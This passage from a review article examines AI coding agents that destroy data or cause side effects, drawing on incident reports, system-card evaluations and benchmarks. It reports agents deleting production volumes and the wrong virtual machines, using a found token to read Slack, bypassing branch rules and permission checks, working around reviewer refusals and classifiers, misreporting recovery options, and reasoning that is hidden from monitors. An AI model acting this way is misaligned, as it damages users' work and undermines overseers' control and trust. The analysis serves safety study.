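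Other users can't count on such a rescue. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost a production database asked for the same kind of recovery and was told that the two cases were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume in Railway's own infrastructure, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens. This customer's data had been deleted by a command run inside the database. An agent with access to both the hosting account and the database could destroy the same tables either way, but the chances of recovering them would be very different.

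Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but a deletion requested directly through Railway's API took effect immediately. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) announced that the delay now applies to both. Before that week, an agent or person who knew how the dashboard worked could reasonably, but wrongly, have expected the API to work the same way.

### What is an agent's confession worth?

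Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume was shared, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this answer as "the agent on the record", and much of the press coverage repeated it.

The model generates its answer as a plausible reply to the whole conversation, which by then contains the rules, the command and the news that production data is gone. A different model that had never worked on the task could write much the same confession from the same transcript. The agent's explanation is believable, and it may have mistaken the volume for a staging one. But it may also have produced the command without representing the environment at all, and we can't tell which from its later answer.

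The Replit case shows how unreliable such answers can be. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data. It also wrote that it had "panicked". People often use that word to explain hasty errors, so it appears in many of the texts a model learns from. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", but he also considered that the agent might not have known about the recovery options.

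An agent's statements about what happened are more useful than its statements about why, because people can check them. The Claude instance that Willison quotes pointed out the stray `~/` in the deletion command while reading a log, and anyone with the log could confirm this. Text that an agent writes before it acts is also better evidence than text it writes afterwards. Grigorev's agent gave its reason for using `terraform destroy` in advance, so it did not invent that reason to explain the damage, though something else may have driven the choice.

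### Why incidents say little about rates

Estimating the risk from "a handful" of deleted home folders requires knowing how often people ran GPT-5.6 with full access. Five cases in 10,000 such sessions would be one in 2,000, which would be alarming for an error this serious, while five in 10 million would be one in 2 million. OpenAI describes the deletions as extremely rare, but only OpenAI has the data to calculate the rate.

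The known cases are also a biased sample. Posts about agents that deleted the right volume don't go viral, and an agent's mistake attracts more attention than the same mistake by an engineer. Grigorev's case made the headline of Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, which also mentions that others have horror stories. People deleted production databases long before agents existed, but the incident reports don't show how often people do so on comparable tasks. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which could mean either that it had compared them carefully or that it had not looked.

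Some reports may not involve an agent's mistake. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a Mac user whose Documents folder had emptied found no command in the session log that deleted or moved it. The computer's Trash had changed five seconds before the first conversation began, so the user suspected the application's setup process. Other reports rely on one person's account. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames the newer GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage, and nobody else appears to have confirmed it.

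Corrections spread more slowly than first reports. The AI-generated summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions "significant data loss" but not the recovery. Counting losses from such entries would overstate the permanent harm.

These incidents probably underrepresent side effects, though. If an agent deletes a database, the loss is obvious and the command is in the agent's log, but if it removes a column and another team's billing job fails overnight, whoever investigates may never connect the two. Hidden dependencies barely appear in these incidents, and that would be true even if agents broke them every day.

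## Do agents miss the danger, or see it and act anyway?

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent seems to have held a false belief about the volume and also acted overeagerly. Better information about the system can correct only the false belief.

### Two explanations for the same deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) draws this distinction between overeager behavior, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, and honest mistakes, such as thinking a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) is the agent's own.

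Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, and the article adapts several examples from it:

- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.
- A user asked for a cleanup of old branches. The agent issued a command to delete remote branches, although the user may have meant only local ones.
- A deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

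The last example is clearly overeager, but the first two are harder to classify. The agent may have believed it had found the right job. Anthropic describes a similar deletion of remote branches as overeager, but also attributes it to "a misinterpreted instruction", which is a false belief about what the user wanted.

It helps to separate an agent's estimate of the risk from its restraint. With the costs assumed earlier for the shop, dropping the `tax_code` column makes sense only if the chance of stopping the invoices is below 0.2%. Suppose the true chance, given what the agent has read, is 10%. An agent that estimates 0.01% and drops the column has misjudged the risk, while one that estimates 10% and still drops it has judged the risk correctly but shown poor restraint. A third agent might never consider the risk.

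### What evidence would separate them?

An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of whether it saw the danger, as the PocketOS confession showed. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) also argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". Researchers learn more by intervening before the agent acts.

| Intervention | If the agent has a false belief | If the agent is overeager |
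|---|---|---|
| Ask who could be harmed | It names nobody | It names the risk, then acts |
| Supply the missing fact | It stops | It carries on |
| Forbid the harmful action explicitly | It may carry on, because it thinks the rule doesn't apply | It stops if it had read its permission too broadly |

Asking an agent about harm also warns it, which may change what it does next. Researchers can avoid this by copying the session just before the risky step. They ask one copy what the command will do and let the other continue undisturbed.

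Anthropic has run the second half of that experiment. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), researchers collected real coding sessions in which this model or Claude Opus 4.6 had acted destructively without explicit permission, for example by deleting files or killing jobs. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had both models choose the next action. The models chose a destructive action less than half the time.

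The same session and prompt can therefore lead to a deletion on one try and a harmless action on the next. If the model firmly held a false belief, it would probably make the deletion more consistently. But its reasoning also varies between tries, and its beliefs may vary with it, so the result doesn't rule out honest mistakes. Each try also covers only one action, so a deletion might have followed a harmless action a step later.

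### Acting after a warning

Some tests start after the agent has met a restriction, which rules out ignorance of that restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests, both built after the company had finished training the model. In the first, the agent meets a barrier in a simulated workplace, such as an error that denies it access. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol saw the barrier and looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

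In the second test, a separate reviewing model has just blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra never did. The two tests use different tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Sol was more willing to work around an error message than an explicit refusal. That fits OpenAI's diagnosis that its coding agents tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

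Clear rules also helped in a test of office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases when it had no policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.0% when it had one. Astra's rate was 0.0% with or without the policy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closest to comparing a model's statements about a limit with its subsequent actions. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the violations therefore depended on the rule being unclear.

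In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope of the task every time but still often exceeded it. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), occasionally after recognizing that they were automated.

Astra appears to have seen the danger and acted anyway, but its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, as it was. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, its behavior is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real system. AISI is running further experiments on this point. OpenAI adds that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope.

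Sometimes an agent's false belief comes from people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude's initial belief that the systems were simulated was therefore an honest mistake. The question of restraint is whether it should have noticed signs that the systems were real and stopped.

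That excuse does not cover the internet connection in AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, because the testers had enabled it deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. In hacking tests, the agent is told to break into things and some safeguards are switched off, so the rate of out-of-scope actions is a poor guide to how often they would occur in database migrations.

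### Evidence from the model's reasoning and internal activity

In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports more direct evidence from interpretability methods, which examine the activity inside a model as well as the text it writes. These methods indicated that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goal, it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive.

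This is evidence that not all such actions are accidents. But an agent can know that a step breaks a rule without knowing what the step will do. For example, it could know that nobody had approved the removal of `tax_code` and still not know that finance reads the column every night.

An agent's written reasoning can show whether it planned a deletion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only the reasoning and tries to tell whether the agent mishandled a user's work. The monitor did better on Sol than on GPT-5.5, because Sol described the deletions and reversions it planned more explicitly. In those cases Sol at least knew it was removing something that existed before it started. OpenAI cautions that this explicitness makes destructive behavior easier to see but does not show that it happens more often.

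Newer models' reasoning may be a less dependable guide to their intentions. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. External testers gave Mythos Preview sessions that already contained small attempts to compromise safety research. In the few cases where it actively continued these attempts, its output contradicted its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The scenario is artificial, but it shows that a plan that looks harmless is only weak evidence that the agent intends no harm.

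### OpenAI's overwriting test

In OpenAI's test for destructive actions, an agent works on an ordinary coding task while the test inserts changes and data that appear to belong to the user. Suppose a developer at the shop is halfway through editing the shipping code when an agent starts renaming a function in the same file. The agent finds lines it did not write. Resetting the file would make its job easier but destroy the developer's work.

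OpenAI reports two scores, which are the first two columns below. The last two follow from them by subtraction. All are shares of attempts.

| Model | User's work intact | Intact and task correct | Intact but task not correct | Work overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% | 41% | 27% |

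An agent can get a high avoidance score by doing too little. One that never touched a file would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. The large gap between the two measures means that about half of the attempts that spared the user's work failed at the task, partly because OpenAI chose challenging tasks.

Sol had the same combined score as GPT-5.5 but did slightly worse overall. It finished the same share of tasks safely, but it overwrote the user's work 5 points more often and failed safely 5 points less often. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had previously tested and deployed its models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without them.

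Neither score shows why an agent overwrote the developer's edits. The agent may have missed them, mistaken them for its own, or noticed them and decided they were in the way.

Anthropic's equivalent test tempts the agent more. The agent is partway through a task in a simulated production system that is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available for guidance. The agent fails if it is destructive, meaning it takes a harmful step nobody authorized, or ineffective, meaning it gives up without looking properly for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in 0.5%, lower than every earlier Claude model tested.

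The tasks have little in common, so those numbers don't show that Mythos Preview is dozens of times safer than Sol. Another model simulates the system, so the test can only contain dangers that its designers or that model thought of. A good score shows that an agent holds back when a danger can be found, which is useful but limited.

### The wrong virtual machines

To see how Sol would behave in ordinary engineering work, OpenAI replayed its own staff's sessions with coding agents. Given the beginning of each session, GPT-5.5 and Sol continued it with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the result for misalignment from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor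 found none by Sol.

Sol reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and it saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasized persistence.

In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware) 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

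Sol may have believed that 5, 6 and 7 were the intended machines under other names, or that they were equally disposable. But it had clear evidence that something was wrong, because the names on the screen did not match the names in the request. The active processes also suggested that somebody was using the machines. Asking the user would have settled the matter. Instead, Sol ran an irreversible command based on an uncertain guess about a name, as the agent did on a smaller scale in the job-cancelling example from Anthropic's log.

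The GPT-5.6 home-folder deletions also involved confusion about names, but a single read-only check would have corrected the agent's belief. Here, Sol already had the list of machine names and went ahead, so more data of the same kind might not have helped.

### Are newer models more restrained?

OpenAI repeated the replay for Astra in September 2026, using 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or roughly one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73, or roughly one per 740. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A company that runs Astra on 10,000 similar tasks a day could still expect about six such flags daily.

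In 9.6% of tasks, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it might have behaved better because it suspected a test. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The researchers also judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so they may have missed some of its misalignment. However, Astra also did better in the tests of warnings and refusals, which depend on what it did, and this suggests that much of the improvement is real.

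OpenAI published four of Astra's flagged cases:

- Astra was investigating duplicate notifications. It took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.
- A user asked for an emergency deployment from an unreviewed branch. Astra rewrote the deployment script to get around a rule that allowed only the main branch.
- Astra was adding fake users to a staging system. When the normal route rejected it, it wrote them directly into the database with administrative access.
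- Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests. It gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

All four concern permission, and in the second and third Astra had already run into a barrier. The second is debatable, because the user had asked for a deployment from exactly that branch. None involves an effect on another team that Astra failed to foresee. The monitor checks for misaligned behavior, so it would probably not flag an agent that believed the shop's column was unused, even if the invoices stopped. A falling flag rate therefore shows better restraint but provides very little evidence about foresight.

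*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is strong for conclusions about rare, extreme situations, but weaker here because everyday engineering tasks are where most agents would cause side effects.

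Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports low rates. In some cases from internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. More rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

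A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can take hundreds. If a task took 100 completions and each carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 1% of tasks would include such a case. Comparing Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's 0.063% therefore doesn't show that Claude is safer. When a model overstates a user's authorization, it is also hard to tell whether it missed the danger or saw it and acted anyway, because it may have misread the request or knowingly stretched it.

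In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. That assessment concerns much larger dangers than the loss of a database. Mowshowitz also complains that judgments about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes".

### Can training teach an agent to avoid side effects?

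Developers also try to reduce side effects during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and OpenAI rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

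OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares several generations of models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 at avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had also added instructions to ask the user about conflicting edits, so training may not account for all of the improvement. But in harder tests, where agents had to undo their own changes after a long session while leaving the user's alone, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work, below its predecessor's 0.18. It had learned not to revert edits that got in its way, but this did not carry over to a task that required it to revert some edits and keep others.

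OpenAI then trained its agents on that situation too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work. It scored 0.52 for reverting exactly the right changes, compared with 0.01 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

An older idea tries to avoid training on one kind of damage at a time by penalizing impact in general. In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. In a simple form, the agent's adjusted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

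R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for the task. The sum runs over the *n* auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is how much of goal *i* the agent could expect to achieve from then on. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the shop's agent earns 1 for dropping `tax_code`, and λ is 0.5. One auxiliary goal is to keep the website running, which has a value of 10 whether or not the column exists. The other is to list customers by tax code, which has a value of 10 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it drops the column. The average change is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so the penalty is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The adjusted reward is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the agent leaves the column alone.

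The agent protects the invoices without knowing that the billing job exists, but this depends on the second goal. With only the first goal, the penalty is zero and the agent drops the column. With both goals, the penalty would be just as large in a shop with no billing job, where dropping the column is harmless and the developer wants it dropped. Lowering λ lets the agent do useful work but also allows more damage.

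Some side effects leave the agent's own options unchanged. In an earlier example, an engineer sped up the shop's customer-data service but changed the order of the list it returned, which sent invoices to the wrong people. An agent that made the same change could still retrieve every customer, so auxiliary goals about access to data would produce no penalty.

Both methods are also limited by the training environment. A reward can depend only on what that environment records, and an agent learns its Q values from the environment or a model of it. If the training copy of the shop has no billing job, dropping the column always earns the full reward. An agent that stops to ask earns no more, and perhaps less if the reward favors speed, so training doesn't reward it for checking first. Adding a billing job to the copy would fix this example, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

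Training can still teach habits that apply more widely. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across many training tasks, then tested whether the effect carried over to an unfamiliar situation. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned one. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this one test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

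This kind of restraint can partly make up for missing foresight. An agent that asks before dropping any column may save the invoices, because dropping a column looks risky even to an agent that doesn't know about the billing job. Asking about everything would not solve the problem, because OpenAI counts needless requests for confirmation as a fault and Anthropic counts giving up too early as one. The agent that speeds up the customer service would probably not ask, because nothing about that change looks dangerous.

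## Do logs, traces and live system state make agents' changes more reliable?

An agent that sees no danger in a change can still learn from the running system that the change caused harm, if it has access to the telemetry and someone asks it to look. This is feedback rather than foresight, which requires live data that points to the harm before the change is made. Much less data of that kind exists.

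### One fault in metrics, traces and logs

Suppose the shop's agent drops `tax_code` at four in the afternoon. By the next morning, the telemetry contains three signs of trouble.

| Data | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The shop sent no invoices overnight, instead of the usual 400 or so | Which program failed |
| Traces | The billing job started at 02:00, sent one query to the database and stopped before it reached the email service | Why the query failed |
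| Logs | At 02:00 the database rejected a query from finance's account because the column `tax_code` does not exist | Who removed the column |

The agent needs the change history to answer the last question, and would find its own migration there. The trace exists only if the finance team set up its script to record it.

All three signs appear ten hours after the change, so they could help an agent restore the column quickly but not foresee the failure. A month of query records could have helped it foresee the failure, because those records describe normal use.

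In one case from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose cloud failures, users were getting errors from an application's front end. The agent used alerts to find when the incident happened, traces and logs to narrow the failures down to front-end traffic, and a map of the services to see which ones the failures affected. The cause was a network policy that blocked the front end. Telemetry narrowed the search, but the agent found the policy in the configuration of Kubernetes, the software that ran the application's programs across many machines.

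### Do debuggers and execution traces help agents repair code?

Runtime information is easiest to test on small programs, where researchers can give a model the same bug with and without it. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use information theory to explain why it should help. Suppose a faulty program has 32 lines, and the fault is equally likely to be on any of them. Finding the line takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A test that reports only pass or fail supplies at most one bit. The program's wrong output supplies at least as much as the verdict, and an execution trace, which records the variables' values at each step, supplies at least as much as the output. If *L* is the faulty line, *b* the verdict, *y* the output and *τ* the trace, then

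I(*L*; *b*) ≤ I(*L*; *y*) ≤ I(*L*; *τ*),

where I is the number of bits by which an observation reduces the uncertainty about *L*. The order holds because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, so information can only disappear along the way.

With a trace, the model also doesn't have to simulate the program. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would get 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. But the inequality describes how much information a trace contains, and a model may extract far less.

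Adnan and Kuhn tested this with four Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They gave each model six more tries at the tasks it had failed to solve after one attempt and five repairs. The model either started afresh on each try, without feedback, or went through a new repair loop in which comments in the failed program showed the values of its variables.

| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
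|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

(The paper's abstract gives a lower success rate for traces on BigCodeBench, 26.7%, than the 29.5% that follows from these counts.)

Traces clearly helped on BigCodeBench, where they also cut the share of repairs that resubmitted identical code from 28% to 8%. They didn't help on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are algorithmic. If a model has misread the problem or chosen the wrong algorithm, the trace accurately records a program that does the wrong thing. Without the comparison with fresh attempts, all 299 repairs would have looked like a benefit of tracing, even though the models could have solved many of those tasks by starting again.

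Newer models need less runtime information to find faults in short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles, typically 8 to 19 lines long, and rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behavior. Three current models had to name the faulty line. From the rewritten code alone, Luna 6 found 96.7% of the faults, Qwen 3.8 found 97.9% and Sol 6.1 found 99.9%. When the prompt told them to use a debugger and run the program, Luna gained 2.1 percentage points, Qwen gained 1.3 and Sol gained nothing. This took 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens as reading the code alone and cost 3.4 to 5 times as much. When the tools were optional, Luna and Qwen kept most of the gain, mainly by running small scripts rather than stepping through the code.

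Real projects leave more room for improvement, but a debugger did not help agents on them in one test. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) tested two open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with either a normal command shell or a Python debugger in its place. With the shell, both models solved 56.7% of the tasks. With the debugger, Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 49.6% and GPT-OSS-120B solved 40.3%. Agents with both tools did no better than agents with the shell alone. An agent with a shell can add print statements and run the program, so the experiment compared two ways of getting runtime information. The models may also have had much more practice with shells during training.

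In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some tasks that the shell agent missed, but Magnuson and colleagues repeated every run three times and found that this was mostly luck. Two runs with the shell together solved more tasks than one run with each tool (62.7% against 60.3% for Nemotron, and 64.7% against 60.0% for GPT-OSS). Researchers who run each agent only once can easily mistake such luck for a benefit of the added tool.

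Results with older models were also mixed. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), prompts with traces did not consistently outperform prompts with only the error, although traces helped GPT-4 on one dataset. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports that a debugging interface designed for agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%, with models such as GPT-4o. Overall, the evidence suggests that runtime information helps most when a model understands what a program is meant to do but cannot find the bug by reading the code.

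### Does telemetry help agents repair a live service?

The closest equivalent for production data is *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026). They caused 302 failures in a demonstration shop made up of many small services, and recorded the system's output before, during and after each one. Each method had to name the faulty service and choose a repair, given either the logs alone, the logs plus Kubernetes events (such as a program restarting), or both plus metrics and the system's state. The table shows how often the repair was valid.

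| Method | Logs | Logs and events | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi with retrieval | 54.6% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen with retrieval | 32.1% | 43.4% | 48.0% |
| LogPrompt | 2.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Simple statistical classifier | 6.6% | 32.4% | 46.0% |

Qwen improved by 16 points, while Kimi did no better with all the data than with the logs. Kimi's small decline is within the variation between parts of the dataset. The classifier, which used a fixed rule to turn its diagnosis into a repair, gained the most and nearly matched Qwen.

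Choosing a repair was harder than diagnosing the fault. With all the data, Qwen named the right service 99% of the time. But even after correctly identifying both the service and the type of fault, language models with retrieval chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62% of cases. For example, a service may fail because it can't look up the address of another service. Restarting it is a natural response but doesn't fix the lookup. An agent can thus read the telemetry correctly and still fail to predict what its own repair will do.

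### How agents do on live cloud systems

Other benchmarks let agents act on a running system, as a site reliability engineer does. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents resolved only 11.4% of such scenarios. Scores have risen since, but the tests have also changed.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts an application with simulated users and then introduces one of 90 problems, such as a wrong network port, a damaged disk sector or a retry storm. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run commands on the system. It submits a diagnosis, which another language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions, and then attempts a repair. A program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

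SREGym was designed partly to avoid flaws in earlier benchmarks. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, another benchmark from 2025, an agent can see the program that causes the fault and switch it off. An agent could also pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing anything.

In SREGym, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 60.7% of runs, but only 53.7% when unrelated minor disturbances happened at the same time. Agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, because they recognized a familiar symptom or kept trying until something worked. A good repair score therefore doesn't show that an agent understood the system.

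Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the task in *SRE-Marathon* more closely resemble a very difficult on-call shift by introducing about 60 faults in an hour, with up to 11 active at once. They removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. They started the agent every two minutes and left it to work out from the alerts whether anything was wrong. Some of the faults were plausible code changes that had passed the service's unit tests but had a harmful side effect. An agent earned a third of the credit for linking the right alerts to a fault, a third for then finding its cause, and a third for then repairing it in time.

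| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Best result | Does it count harm from the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | A saved copy of the telemetry and configuration | 47% for naming the causes | No repair takes place |
| Qi and colleagues | Recorded telemetry from one failure | 60.3% valid repairs | No |
| SREGym | A live system with one problem, sometimes with several faults | 60.7% for diagnosis and repair | Only if the system is still unhealthy at the end |
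| SRE-Marathon | A live system with overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 | Yes |

In SRE-Marathon, an agent that combined a language model with fixed rules for grouping alerts scored highest. A program that used only fixed rules came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The low repair rate partly reflects the pace of the test, since one simple agent fully handled 16.7% of the faults when there were only five. The models were also cheap (Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna), and all four benchmarks used older or cheaper models than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would probably score higher.

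Tian and colleagues measured harm in two ways. They counted actions on services outside the incident, which were 22% to 35% of the worst agent's actions. They also measured the share of users' requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and compared the total with a run that had the same faults but no agent. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left users worse off than in the run without an agent, one of them by half. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, by 1%. Small differences mean little, because an agent that apparently changed nothing still scored 1% and 7% better than the run without an agent. But the larger differences suggest that a weak model with permission to make repairs can make things much worse for users.

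### Why the information goes unused

Agents that can inspect logs, traces and live state often don't. In early runs, Magnuson and colleagues' agent kept changing the code without inspecting anything, so they locked the editing tool until it had used the debugger at least once. In SREGym, Claude Code and Codex read plenty of logs through Kubernetes, but queries to the dedicated observability tools made up only 2% to 3% of their actions. An agent built for operations work used those tools at least five times as often, yet Claude Code had the higher combined score, so more queries do not guarantee better results. Where the agent looks matters more. When Clark and colleagues simulated a failing disk, no agent proposed checking the disk, and all of them blamed the application's error handling.

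Agents also misread what they find. In SREGym, they tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Several later came across evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit their first diagnosis. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how open-source models diagnose cloud failures, lists a similar reasoning failure in which the model does not withdraw a claim that later evidence contradicts.

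The volume of data is also a problem. Each failure that Qi and colleagues recorded produced about 42,000 log entries. In ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes, which lowered their scores.

Finally, an agent can start the correct repair too late. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified a service that was failing because of a bad release. It tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a third change that the benchmark's rules blocked. It then started the correct repair two minutes before the time limit for the fault, which did not leave enough time for the repair to work.

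### When someone else changes the code

In the debugger and cloud tests, the agent had to investigate a system it did not know. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents notice a change in files they are already working on. Users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions the paper analyzed.

Tan and colleagues gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the relevant code, the benchmark edited that code and sent a message attributing the edit to the user. The edits averaged seven lines, and there could be up to three per task. Each looked reasonable but conflicted with the task. In the shop's price bug, for example, a developer might add a line that strips the comma from every price before it reaches `parse_price`. The agent could then write a correct fix for "12,50", and the shop would still list the item at 1,250. To confirm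 each conflict, Tan and colleagues checked that the known correct repair passed the tests on its own but failed them when combined with the edit.

| Model | Solved working alone | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

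The nine models' average score fell by 7.7 points. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max performed about equally well alone but very differently once the code changed, so an ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model handles changed code.

The drop in scores came from the conflicting edits, not from the interruption itself. Seven of the models lost an average of 7.2 points with conflicting edits, but only 0.1 points when the edits were helpful but incomplete. Messages without edits also had little effect. When the benchmark made the conflicting edits without telling the agent, all four models in that test did worse, by 1 to 9.5 points.

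Tan and colleagues then examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone, and found that the conflicting code was still there at the end of 63.3% of them. They link the failures to agents not inspecting the changed code again or testing the behavior it affects. Models that removed or revised the conflicting code more often also tended to lose less performance.

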